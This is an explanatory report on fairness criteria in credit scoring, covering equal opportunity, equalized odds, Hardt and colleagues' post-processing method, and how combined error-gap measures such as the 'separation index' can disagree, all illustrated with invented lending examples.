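# Equal opportunity, equalized odds and combined error-rate measures in credit scoring

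## How a lending model's errors are counted

Credit scoring uses statistical models to predict whether loan applicants will repay. Lenders who act on these predictions sometimes approve applicants who default and sometimes refuse applicants who would have repaid. Several fairness measures compare how often each error occurs in different groups, such as women and men. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two that recur throughout the literature. Equal opportunity requires that applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group. Equalized odds also requires this for applicants who would default. Other measures combine the two comparisons in a single number. All of these measures are calculated from the same four counts for each group: approved applicants who would repay, approved applicants who would default, refused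 applicants who would repay, and refused applicants who would default.

The groups at issue are usually defined by a legally protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, discrimination through a neutral rule that burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. Disparate impact is now in dispute for credit in the United States. A 2026 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule drops it under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act but not under the Fair Housing Act or state law, according to the law-firm publication Financial Services Perspectives (2026). Civil-rights and community groups are challenging the rule in federal court (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

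### From a score to a decision

Lenders build a scoring model from the records of past accounts. FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the manual that Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation examiners use for credit card lending, describes the usual steps in text that dates from 2007. The modeler draws a sample, normally at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applications, and looks for characteristics that separate good from bad, such as past credit performance, current debts and time with the present employer. An applicant earns points for each characteristic, and the total is the score. Lenders define a bad account differently, but for mainstream borrowers the label normally covers any account 90 days or more behind, so a "defaulter" in this literature may be someone who paid very late.

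A raw score only ranks people. To turn it into a probability, the lender has to compare scores with later repayment and adjust them to match. From here on, the score R is the predicted chance, between 0 and 1, that an applicant will repay. Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if they would default. The lender picks a cutoff t, approves everyone with R ≥ t (Ŷ = 1) and refuses everyone else (Ŷ = 0). *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) and *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) also give the value 1 to the good borrower.

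The cutoff depends on how much the lender gains from a good loan and loses on a default. Suppose a good loan earns 1 unit and a default costs k units. An applicant with repayment chance p then brings an expected gain of p − k(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above k/(k + 1). The Philadelphia Fed's interactive study *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* assumes that four good loans make up for one default, which gives a break-even cutoff of 0.80. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, uses a hypothetical cost six times the gain, which gives a cutoff of 6/7, or about 0.86. Both ratios are illustrations, not estimates of any real lender's costs.

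Even accurate scores lead to both kinds of error. If 100 applicants have an accurate score of 0.80, 80 would repay and 20 would default, but the lender can't tell them apart from its data and has to treat them all alike. Approving them produces 20 bad loans, while refusing them turns away 80 people who would have repaid. Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only better information can reduce both.

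### The four outcomes

Each applicant falls into one cell of what statisticians call a confusion table.

| | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Model approves (Ŷ = 1) | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP): a false approval |
| Model refuses (Ŷ = 0) | False negative (FN): a false denial | True negative (TN) |

The positive decision is approval and the positive outcome is repayment, here and in every later section.

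Whichever measure is chosen, the bottom row is a problem because a lender never finds out what a refused applicant would have done, as the Philadelphia Fed points out. Its researchers had to estimate those outcomes. Scorecard builders use "reject inference", a set of assumptions about how rejected applicants would have performed, because lending to them just to find out would cost too much, according to the FDIC. Hurlin and colleagues add that the borrowers whose outcomes lenders do observe are not a random selection, because a loan officer chose them. Any false denial rate for real applicants therefore either rests on an estimate or describes only people whom some lender had already approved.

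An invented example avoids the difficulty because we can stipulate whether each applicant would repay. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 would repay in Group A and 800 in Group B. A lender's model, Model 1, approves 720 of the 900 repayers and 30 of the 100 defaulters in Group A. In Group B, it approves 560 of the 800 repayers and 40 of the 200 defaulters.

### The rates

Raw counts are awkward to compare when the groups contain different numbers of repayers, so the measures use shares, which an analyst computes separately within each group:

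- The repayment rate is the share of a group's applicants who would repay if given the loan: P(Y = 1), or (TP + FN) divided by all applicants. Statisticians call it the base rate.
- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of would-be repayers whom the model approves: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) = TP / (TP + FN).
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of would-be repayers whom the model refuses: P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1) = FN / (TP + FN), which equals 1 − TPR.
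- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of would-be defaulters whom the model approves: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0) = FP / (FP + TN).
- Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, the share of repayers whom the model approves and the share of defaulters whom it refuses: (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2.

For Model 1 they come out as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment rate | 900 / 1,000 = 0.90 | 800 / 1,000 = 0.80 |
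| TPR | 720 / 900 = 0.80 | 560 / 800 = 0.70 |
| FNR | 180 / 900 = 0.20 | 240 / 800 = 0.30 |
| FPR | 30 / 100 = 0.30 | 40 / 200 = 0.20 |
| Balanced accuracy | (0.80 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.75 | (0.70 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.75 |
| Approval rate | 750 / 1,000 = 75% | 600 / 1,000 = 60% |

Using the wrong denominator changes these rates. The Philadelphia Fed describes the TPR in words as the percentage of applicants who get a loan and will repay. Taken literally, that is 720 out of 1,000 in Group A, or 72%, but the formula beside it divides by the repayers alone and gives 80%. A similar mistake with the FPR causes a larger error. In Group B, the model approves 20% of the people who would default, but those 40 people make up under 7% of the 600 loans, which is the figure a bank sees if it looks only at its own loan book.

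Balanced accuracy exists because plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, makes a model look better than it is when most people repay. A lender who approved every applicant in Group A would be right 90% of the time but would approve every defaulter. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as deciding by coin toss. Model 1's plain accuracy is 79% in Group A and 72% in Group B, but its balanced accuracy is 0.75 in both, even though it refuses repayers more often in Group B and approves defaulters more often in Group A.

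### Comparing the groups

Demographic parity is the requirement that the approval rate be the same in every group: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B), where G is the applicant's group. Model 1 misses it by 15 percentage points. The gap has two sources, which the identity

approval rate = TPR × repayment rate + FPR × (1 − repayment rate)

pulls apart. If Model 1 applied Group A's TPR and FPR to Group B, it would approve 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20, or 70%, of Group B. Five of the fifteen points therefore come from the lower repayment rate, and ten come from the different rates at which the model approves repayers and defaulters in the two groups.

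Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. A lender can satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect model whenever repayment rates differ between groups. If 90% of Group A and 80% of Group B would repay, a perfect model would approve exactly those percentages and so violate parity.

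Predictive parity holds when the share of approved applicants who repay is the same in every group: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B). Under Model 1, 720 of 750 approved applicants in Group A repay (96%), compared with 560 of 600 in Group B (about 93.3%). *The more the merrier* (2025), a paper on fairness methods for credit scoring, calls this condition sufficiency at a threshold. *Fair Models in Credit* (2023), which studies discrimination across combinations of characteristics, calls it "predictive rate parity".

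Calibration concerns the score before anyone applies a cutoff. A score has this property if, among applicants given the same predicted chance of repaying, that share does repay, in every group: P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r for each score r and group g. The counts for Model 1 do not reveal its scores, but one possible set is this:

| Score R | Group A: applicants (repayers) | Group B: applicants (repayers) |
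|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 750 (720) | 500 (480) |
| 0.80 | none | 100 (80) |
| 0.72 | 250 (180) | none |
| 0.60 | none | 400 (240) |

The scores here are perfectly calibrated in both groups, and a single cutoff of 0.80 reproduces all of Model 1's decisions. Predictive parity still fails, because the approved applicants in Group A all score 0.96, while those in Group B include 100 people who score 0.80. According to *Classification*, turning a many-valued score into a yes or no typically destroys calibration. A lender's well-calibrated score therefore does not show that its loans perform equally well across groups, let alone that its error rates match.

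The same table shows how much error rates can depend on the cutoff. With the six-to-one cost ratio and a cutoff of 0.86, the 100 applicants at 0.80 no longer qualify. Group B's TPR falls from 0.70 to 0.60 and its FPR from 0.20 to 0.10, while Group A's rates do not change. An error rate describes a score and a cutoff together, so a figure for "the model" means little unless the lender's cutoff is known.

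Ordinary training also moves a model towards calibration without any fairness constraint, at least where group membership can be inferred well enough from the other data. Hurlin and colleagues conclude that sufficiency, the broader condition that includes calibration, is not a strict test of fairness.

### A second model

Suppose the lender replaces Model 1 with Model 2, which makes the same decisions for Group A. In Group B, Model 2 still approves 560 repayers but approves 80 defaulters instead of 40. Group B's TPR stays at 0.70, while its FPR doubles to 0.40. Its balanced accuracy drops to 0.65, and the share of its approved applicants who repay drops to 560 of 640, or 87.5%.

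Under Model 2, the number of Group B applicants who receive loans they would repay does not increase overall, and 40 more people default. Group B's approval rate still rises from 60% to 64%, which reduces the gap from demographic parity from 15 percentage points to 11. Model 2 is therefore an improvement if only approval rates are considered.

Each error gap is Group B's rate minus Group A's. The TPR gap is −0.10 under both models, but the FPR gap is −0.10 under Model 1 and +0.10 under Model 2. Model 1 therefore approves both repayers and defaulters less often in Group B than in Group A. Model 2 approves Group B's repayers less often and its defaulters more often, so it separates repayers from defaulters less well in Group B than in Group A.

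### Which outcome is "positive"?

Many papers on credit reverse the labels. *Classification* explains that when the task is to find high-risk people, analysts commonly make default the "positive" outcome, which swaps false positives and false negatives. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) does this, so its false positives are clients whom the model wrongly rates as high risk. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, also describe false positives as "qualified applicants denied credit".

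In a paper that reverses the labels, the FPR is what this report calls the FNR, and vice versa. Model 1's results are especially easy to misread because its FPR and FNR are 0.30 and 0.20 in Group A, and 0.20 and 0.30 in Group B. Reversing the labels swaps the two groups' results, so a reader who missed the switch would attribute each group's error rates to the other.

Some criteria change meaning when default, rather than repayment, is the positive class. Equalized odds stays the same because it covers both error rates, whatever they are called. "Equal true positive rates" now requires the model to identify the same share of defaulters in each group, and it no longer takes account of refused applicants who would have repaid. Predictive parity now compares the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, instead of the share of approved applicants who repay. Under Model 1, that share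 is 28% in Group A and 40% in Group B.

The meaning of a legal claim can also reverse depending on which outcome is labeled positive. Kumar and colleagues write that anti-discrimination law is much more concerned with false positives than with false negatives. By false positives they mean creditworthy people whom the lender refused. Under the labels in this section, the same claim would refer to borrowers who received loans and defaulted. Readers therefore need to know which outcome is defined as positive before reading any table of error rates.

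## Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Equal opportunity and equalized odds both compare people who have the same eventual outcome but belong to different groups. As Hardt and colleagues define it, a lender's decision Ŷ satisfies equalized odds if it is independent of the group G given the outcome Y. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, this means that

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0.

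The equation makes the TPRs equal when y = 1 and the FPRs equal when y = 0. Equal opportunity requires only the y = 1 case, so a lender can satisfy it regardless of how it treats applicants who would default.

Model 1 from the invented example fails both tests because it approves 80% of Group A's repayers and 70% of Group B's. To pass equal opportunity without changing its decisions in Group A, it would have to approve 640 of Group B's 800 repayers instead of 560. Equalized odds would also require it to approve 60 of Group B's 200 defaulters instead of 40. Equal opportunity does not distinguish Model 1 from Model 2 because both have the same TPR gap, even though Model 2 makes twice as many bad loans in Group B.

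### Why not ignore the group?

Hardt and colleagues reject the alternative of removing race or sex from the data because other features can reveal group membership, a problem they call redundant encoding. How serious it is depends on the data. The *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) tested a scoring model built only from credit records. Federal Reserve staff re-estimated the model using people of a single race, reasoning that any characteristic that was only a stand-in for race would then lose its weight. Scores barely changed, and the staff concluded that none of the model's characteristics was a substantial proxy for race. They did find that the length of a person's credit history was a partial proxy for age. A lender whose model uses hundreds of other variables can't assume it would get the same result.

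Blindness also does not guarantee equal error rates, even without proxies. Model 1 could be entirely blind, since it applies one cutoff of 0.80 to everyone, yet it refuses repayers more often in Group B. Leaving out group membership can also miscalibrate the scores. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a fintech lender, notes that including race and gender in risk models can correct miscalibration but would violate US fair lending law.

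Demographic parity permits careless selection in one group and rules out a perfect model when repayment rates differ between groups. Hardt and colleagues add that the carelessness can be unintentional, as when a lender has little training data on one group. Equalized odds avoids both problems because a perfect model always satisfies it, and a lender can't make up for refusing borrowers who would repay by approving others who would default.

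Equal opportunity is a weaker version of equalized odds for cases where one outcome is the "advantaged" one, such as repaying a loan. It sets no condition on applicants who will default, so the lender usually keeps more of its profit than under equalized odds.

### How the method works

Hardt and colleagues use post-processing, which changes how the lender turns scores into decisions without changing the scoring model. The lender sets it up using the scores, groups and outcomes of past borrowers, then applies it using only a new applicant's score and group. Whether the law lets a lender use the group in this way is a separate question.

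The first step is to plot the FPR and TPR that each possible cutoff would produce, separately for each group. The result is the group's ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic), with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical. Refusing everyone puts the lender at the bottom left, and approving everyone puts it at the top right. A worthless score follows the diagonal between those corners, while a good one rises steeply towards the top left. The scores listed earlier for Model 1 give these points:

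| Lowest score approved | Group A: FPR, TPR | Group B: FPR, TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody approved | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0.96 | 0.30, 0.80 | 0.10, 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.30, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.70 |
| 0.72 | 1, 1 | 0.20, 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

For equal opportunity, the lender needs points at the same height on the two curves. If scores are finely graded, the curves have no gaps, so the lender can pick any TPR and find a cutoff in each group that produces it. Two ordinary cutoffs are enough. (The invented scores are too coarse for this, so here the lender would have to draw lots among people with the same score.)

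Equalized odds requires a point that lies on both curves, and the only such points in the table are refusing everyone and approving everyone. Real curves may also cross somewhere in between, but the crossing may be a poor trade-off for the lender. With several groups, the curves are unlikely to all cross at the same point.

Hardt and colleagues get around this with randomization. If a lender applies a strict cutoff to a randomly chosen half of a group and a lenient cutoff to the other half, the group's FPR and TPR lie midway between the points for the two cutoffs. Changing the share of the group given each cutoff lets the lender reach any point on the line between them, and mixing other cutoffs lets it reach any point between the group's curve and the diagonal. Both groups can have the same pair of rates if that pair lies on or below both curves. At each FPR, the highest TPR both groups can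 reach is therefore that of the group for which the score performs worse.

In the example, when straight lines join the points, the two curves cross at an FPR of 3/11 (about 0.27) and a TPR of 8/11 (about 0.73). To reach these rates, the lender gives each Group A applicant who scores 0.96 a 10/11 chance of approval. In Group B, it approves everyone who scores 0.80 or more and gives each applicant who scores 0.60 a 1/11 chance. The lender therefore randomly refuses some applicants with a 96% chance of repaying and approves some with a 60% chance.

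Finally, the lender chooses the most profitable of the available points. Suppose again that a good loan earns 1 unit and a default costs 4. The two groups together contain 1,700 repayers and 300 defaulters, so if both groups have the same rates, profit is 1,700 × TPR − 1,200 × FPR. To the left of the crossing, raising the FPR by one percentage point costs 12 units but earns about 45 from additional repayers. To the right, it still costs 12 but earns only about 6, so the lender chooses the crossing. For equal opportunity, the lender instead searches over the common TPR, finding the cutoff in each group that reaches each TPR at the lowest cost.

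| Rule | Group A: TPR, FPR | Group B: TPR, FPR | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit (Model 1) | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.20 | 1,000 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.70, 0.26 | 0.70, 0.20 | 925 |
| Equalized odds | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.73, 0.27 | 909 |
| Demographic parity | 0.64, 0.24 | 0.70, 0.20 | 880 |

In the equal opportunity row, the lender closes the TPR gap in the most profitable way, which is to refuse 90 more repayers in Group A, and nobody in Group B gains anything. The lender could instead raise Group B's TPR to 0.80 by approving a third of the people in that group who score 0.60. This would give loans to 80 more repayers and about 53 more defaulters, and profit would fall to 867. Both policies satisfy equal opportunity exactly, so a regulator who wanted more lending to Group B would have to require it separately.

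Hardt and colleagues prove that adjusting a finished score works as well as training a fair model from the start if the score is the best possible prediction from the available data, and nearly as well if the score is close to it. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested this approach against rival methods by training about 11,000 models on six datasets. Setting separate cutoffs for each group on the most accurate model matched or beat every other method at every level of error-rate disparity. There are theoretical counterexamples, but none appeared in these datasets. The data were census and medical-expenditure records, so the result carries over to lending only if credit data behave similarly. Cruz and Hardt say that their work does not address whether anyone should equalize error rates.

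### The FICO illustration

Hardt and colleagues illustrated the rules in 2016 with 301,536 credit scores from 2003. They call these FICO scores, but the Federal Reserve, which assembled the data, lists them as TransUnion's TransRisk Account Management Scores. The groups in the sample are Asian, Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white. A person counts as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months.

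The imagined lender breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting, which corresponds to a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime loans. A false approval then costs about 4.6 times as much as a false denial. Hardt and colleagues worked out the most profitable cutoffs under each rule:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs, no fairness constraint | 100% |
| One cutoff for all groups (race-blind) | 99.3% |
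| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Under the race-blind rule, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Demographic parity reversed this pattern. Equalized odds cost the lender well over twice as much as equal opportunity, because the score predicts best for white borrowers and the lender can't use that extra accuracy. Equalized odds also made lending more conservative, so non-defaulters in every group found it slightly harder to get a loan.

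The percentages depend heavily on the set-up. An 18% chance of default on any account corresponds to only about a 2% chance of default on a new loan. Hardt and colleagues used the broader measure because the difference between their two criteria is clearer at a higher default rate. They also treated the scores as fixed, whereas a real lender could respond by building a better model. The study shows how to calculate the cost of each rule, but its figures are not reliable estimates of what a lender would lose today.

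*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to the same data, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and shows how randomization affects individual applicants. White applicants scoring 25 and 49.5 each had a 50% chance of a loan, although the one scoring 25 was 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant scoring 24.5 had no chance, despite having nearly the same risk as the one scoring 25. Black applicants between their own two cutoffs had a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant had at any score. Small and colleagues replace the fixed odds between cutoffs with odds that rise smoothly with the score, and report that this keeps the error rates equal. The change makes the jumps in odds smaller, but chance still decides some applications.

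The cause of a gap in error rates cannot be identified from the gap alone. Hardt and colleagues prove this by constructing two scenarios in which scores, groups and outcomes follow exactly the same statistical pattern. In one, the most accurate score combines a person's financial activity with a marker of their group, such as the language they speak at home. Using the marker looks like profiling. In the other, repayment depends only on wealth, the groups differ in wealth, and the score measures wealth. Any test based only on scores, groups and outcomes must therefore give the same result in both scenarios. For this reason, they present their criteria as a way to find problems worth investigating, not as proof that a score is fair or unfair.

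### Who pays for poor prediction?

Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalizing TPRs gives lenders an incentive to improve their predictions. A lender that only maximizes profit may not find it worthwhile to learn how to assess a small group, and may therefore refuse the group's good borrowers. If it has to equalize TPRs, it must approve them at the same rate as good borrowers in other groups and absorb the extra defaults. The lender then bears the losses from poor prediction, which it can reduce by collecting better data. Equalized odds strengthens the incentive, because poor prediction in even a small group constrains the lender's decisions about all applicants.

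Fu, Aseri and colleagues, in *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, reach the opposite conclusion, that equal opportunity can leave both groups worse off if the market is risky enough. In their model, a lender chooses how much to spend on accuracy, and each dollar improves prediction more for the regular group than for the protected one. Equal opportunity forces the lender to turn away some safer applicants from the regular group or accept riskier ones from the protected group. The lender therefore earns less from improving accuracy and spends less on it. With a worse model, it becomes more cautious and raises its cutoffs. In a risky enough market, the protected group's cutoff ends up higher than it would have been under a group-blind rule.

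The two papers disagree about how a lender can use better data. Hardt and colleagues consider a lender that can improve its predictions for the poorly predicted group by learning more about that group. Fu and colleagues assume that spending always improves predictions more for the regular group, so the other group remains less well predicted. Neither paper measures how much real lenders invest. The incentive argument therefore isn't enough to decide whether lenders should adopt either criterion, though Fu and colleagues show that the promised benefit is not automatic.

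### Do false approvals matter for fairness?

The choice between the two criteria depends on whether it matters if a lender approves would-be defaulters at different rates in different groups. Supporters of equal opportunity say that only creditworthy applicants have a claim to equal treatment. In their view, someone who would default was not owed a loan, so they are not wronged if would-be defaulters in another group are approved more often. *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification* (2021) recommends equal opportunity where false denials harm society much more than false approvals, and gives loans as an example. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey of fairness criteria, similarly argues that approving as many deserving applicants as possible does more for fairness in lending than ensuring that everyone who gets a loan deserves it. It adds that lenders' own interests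 favor the opposite priority.

Supporters of equalized odds reply that a lender judged only on false denials can lend carelessly to one group. *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification* notes that equalized odds prevents a lender from trading one kind of error for the other across groups. *Fair Models in Credit* adopts equalized odds as its main criterion, citing an argument by Kozodoi and colleagues that this criterion accounts for the costs of both errors to customers and lenders. Part of that argument depends on whether borrowers are worse off with a loan they can't repay.

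The arguments for equal opportunity and equalized odds are both incomplete. If false denials are worse than false approvals, they should count for more, but that doesn't mean false approvals should count for nothing. If false approvals are costly, lenders have a reason to make few of them, but it takes a further argument to show that they should be equally common in every group. The best candidate is the charge of carelessness, which can be tested on an example.

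### Approving almost everyone in one group

Suppose a lender has a model for Group A that approves 95% of repayers and only 10% of defaulters. It has no model for Group B, so it approves 95% of that group at random. Its TPR is 95% in both groups, which satisfies equal opportunity.

In Group A the lender approves 855 repayers and 10 defaulters, so about 1% of its loans default. In Group B it approves 760 repayers and 190 defaulters, so 20% default. The lender can satisfy equal opportunity this way at any TPR, by approving a random share of one group equal to the share of repayers it approves in the other. *Machine learning fairness notions* gives a more extreme example, in which an employer satisfies equal opportunity by hiring one of two qualified women and one of two qualified men, but also hires 94 unqualified men.

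The lender's own interest does not always guard against using a lottery in Group B. If a default costs four times what a good loan earns, the lottery breaks even. Using the Group B scores from the earlier example to reach the same TPR of 95% would earn only 67 units. If building a model for Group B costs more than that, a lender committed to that TPR does better with the lottery.

Equalized odds rules this policy out, because the lender would also have to keep the FPR in Group B down to 10%, and it cannot do that with a lottery that approves 95% of repayers. However, a lender that approved all applicants in both groups without screening them would still satisfy equalized odds, because its TPR and FPR would be 100% in each group.

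A defender of equal opportunity can accept these figures because creditworthy people in Group B are refused no more often than those in Group A, and can treat the bad loans as a matter for consumer protection or bank supervision. But the policy can also affect creditworthy people later. Group B now has a record of frequent default, partly because the lender did not try to select good borrowers, and other lenders may learn from that record. *Machine learning fairness notions* describes this danger for demographic parity, and a lottery creates it under equal opportunity too. The borrowers' own records may also suffer. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean et al., 2018) shows that equalizing TPRs can raise a group's average credit score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Equal opportunity measures whether creditworthy people in each group get loans from this lender today, but not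 whether the lender assessed both groups with equal care.

### Two fair lenders, one unfair market

Equal opportunity aims to give repayers in each group equal access to credit, but it can fail to do so when borrowers can apply to more than one lender, as most can. *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) considers two lenders that each satisfy equal opportunity. Suppose each lender approves 60% of repayers in both groups. For one group, the lenders use their own data and models, which make mistakes independently. For the other, neither lender has enough data, so both buy the same model from one supplier. Then 84% of repayers in the first group can get approved by at least one lender, compared with 60% in the second.

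In the first group, the chance that both lenders refuse a repayer is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so 84% of repayers get at least one offer. In the second group, the two lenders always make the same decision, so only 60% get an offer.

| Offers received | Independent decisions | Identical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 40% |
| One | 48% | 0% |
| Two | 36% | 60% |
| At least one | 84% | 60% |

The average number of offers per repayer is 1.2 in both groups. The unfairness therefore depends on the assumption that a borrower needs only one loan. If a second offer were worth as much as the first, the gap would disappear, and if it were worth more, the group with identical decisions would be better off. The assumption seems closer to the truth for someone seeking a single mortgage or car loan, although a second offer might still help them get a better price.

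In general, if the lenders' false denial rates are β₁ and β₂, the market gap is

√(β₁(1 − β₁)) × √(β₂(1 − β₂)) × |ρ_A − ρ_B|,

where ρ is the correlation between the two lenders' decisions about repayers in each group. With equal rates, and correlations of 0 and 1, this reduces to β(1 − β), which gives the 24 points in the example. The gap can be larger still. If the lenders never refuse the same repayer in one group and always refuse the same ones in the other, everyone in the first group gets an offer and the gap is 40 points.

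Unequal access to lenders has a similar effect. Suppose the models are independent in both groups, but Group A's members can apply to both lenders while each member of Group B can apply to only one. The figures are again 84% and 60%, even though each lender treats the repayers who apply to it equally.

Equalized odds would not solve the problem, because it too applies to one lender at a time. If each lender also approved 20% of defaulters in both groups, 36% of defaulters would get at least one offer with independent decisions, and 20% with identical ones. An examiner would have to follow the same applicants across lenders to find this gap, because each lender would pass when checked separately.

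Gradwohl and colleagues also show that making each lender fairer can make the market less fair. In one of their examples, two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of repayers in one group and 20% in the other, but their decisions overlap so that 10% of repayers in each group get no offer from either. When both lenders reduce the 20% to 10%, fewer repayers in the second group go without an offer, while the first group's figure stays at 10%. This opens a gap between the groups, although no one is worse off. In another example, one lender makes no mistakes but serves only one group. The other lender serves both groups and makes mistakes only in the group the first lender serves, so every repayer gets at least one offer. If the second lender equalizes its error rates by making mistakes at the same rate in both groups, some repayers in the other group lose their only offer.

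To see how often this happens, the researchers trained simple models on about 890,000 Lending Club loans from 2007 to 2015. The data do not record race or sex, so the researchers compared people with and without a mortgage. In three experiments, both lenders served everyone. Adjusting each lender's model for equal opportunity widened the market gap in roughly three-quarters or more of runs with 300 training examples, and in 16% to 30% of runs with 100,000. In a fourth experiment, where one lender served only people with mortgages, the effect had vanished by 100,000 examples. These percentages are how often the gap grew, not how much it grew. In the one run the paper describes in detail, the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points.

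## Measures that combine the two error gaps

A lender whose model violates equalized odds has two gaps to examine, one in the FPR and one in the TPR. Researchers who compare many models, and auditors who want a simple pass mark, often combine the two gaps into one number. The four common formulas for doing this can give conflicting results for the same model, and two of them can equal zero when neither gap is zero.

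As before, each gap is Group B's rate minus Group A's. Let a be the FPR gap and b the TPR gap. Because the FNR equals 1 − TPR, the FNR gap is −b. The absolute value of a number x, written |x|, is its size without its sign.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Model 1 (a = −0.10, b = −0.10) | Model 2 (a = +0.10, b = −0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed average index | Add a and b, take the absolute value, halve it | 0.10 | 0 |
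| Balanced-accuracy gap | Subtract b from a, take the absolute value, halve it | 0 | 0.10 |
| Mean absolute gap | Take the absolute values of a and b, then average them | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Larger gap | Take the absolute values of a and b, then keep the larger | 0.10 | 0.10 |

### What each formula measures

The signed average index, |a + b|/2, measures a difference in leniency. The average of a group's TPR and FPR is the approval rate the group would have if half its applicants would repay, so the index is the demographic parity gap recalculated with a 50% repayment rate in both groups. For Model 1, the average is 55% in Group A and 45% in Group B, which gives an index of 10 points. Model 2 approves a smaller share of repayers in Group B than in Group A, but a larger share of defaulters. These gaps cancel, so the average is 55% in both groups and the index is zero.

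The balanced-accuracy gap, |a − b|/2, measures the difference between groups in how well the model separates repayers from defaulters. Balanced accuracy is (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2, so subtracting Group A's value from Group B's gives (b − a)/2. This signed difference is 0 for Model 1 and −0.10 for Model 2, which has lower balanced accuracy in Group B.

The other two measures follow from these by simple algebra. If a and b have the same sign, |a| + |b| equals |a + b|. If they have opposite signs, it equals |a − b|. Whichever case applies, the other expression is no larger. Therefore

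(|a| + |b|)/2 = the larger of |a + b|/2 and |a − b|/2.

The mean absolute gap is always equal to the signed average index or the balanced-accuracy gap, whichever is greater. A similar argument shows that the larger gap is their sum:

the larger of |a| and |b| = |a + b|/2 + |a − b|/2.

Suppose the FPR gap is +0.05 and the TPR gap is −0.15. The absolute values of the signed average index and the balanced-accuracy gap are then 0.05 and 0.10. The mean absolute gap equals the larger of these two values, 0.10, and the larger of the absolute FPR and TPR gaps equals their sum, 0.15. These relations follow from the definitions, so they hold for every model and dataset.

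All four measures give a one-percentage-point gap in FPR the same weight as a one-point gap in TPR, although most applicants repay. In Group B, a 10-point TPR gap affects 80 people and a 10-point FPR gap affects 20. An analyst can weight the two gaps differently, but then has to justify the weights.

### The separation index in print

Credit researchers often measure equalized odds with the "separation" index of Kozodoi and colleagues. It is surprisingly hard to say which of the four measures this is. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* describes the index as "the average absolute difference" between the groups' false positive and false negative rates. Those words suggest the mean absolute gap, which removes the signs before averaging. The formula printed beneath them adds first and removes the sign afterwards:

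½ |(FPR gap) + (FNR gap)|.

The FNR gap is −b, so this measure equals |a − b|/2, which is the balanced-accuracy gap. *The more the merrier* has the same mismatch between its wording and its formula. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* used the FNR in the formula before that 2025 paper did.

Kozodoi and colleagues warn in their code repository that Equation 5 in the publisher's PDF contains a typo and that the group subscripts in its last term should be swapped. If Equation 5 is the formula that the two later papers reproduce, the swap reverses the sign of the FNR gap, which turns it into the TPR gap. The intended index would then be |a + b|/2, the signed average index. Their code is consistent with this reading, since it includes a customized version of AIF360, an open-source toolkit whose "average odds difference" also adds the FPR and TPR gaps.

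The "separation index" could therefore mean three things:

| Version | Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description in words | Mean absolute gap | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The formula in the two later papers | Balanced-accuracy gap | 0 | 0.10 |
| That formula with the subscripts swapped | Signed average index | 0.10 | 0 |

Readers can't interpret a published separation score of zero without knowing which version of the measure produced it. For Kozodoi and colleagues' own results, the code is the best guide to which version was used.

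*Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* uses the symbol SP for both signed formulas, the FNR version in its literature review and the TPR version among the measures for its experiments. The paper also describes equalized odds as requiring the FPR to equal the FNR within each group, which is a different condition. A model whose FPR and FNR were both 10% in Group A and both 40% in Group B would meet that condition. Its signed average index would be zero (a = +0.30, b = −0.30), even though both errors are four times as common in Group B.

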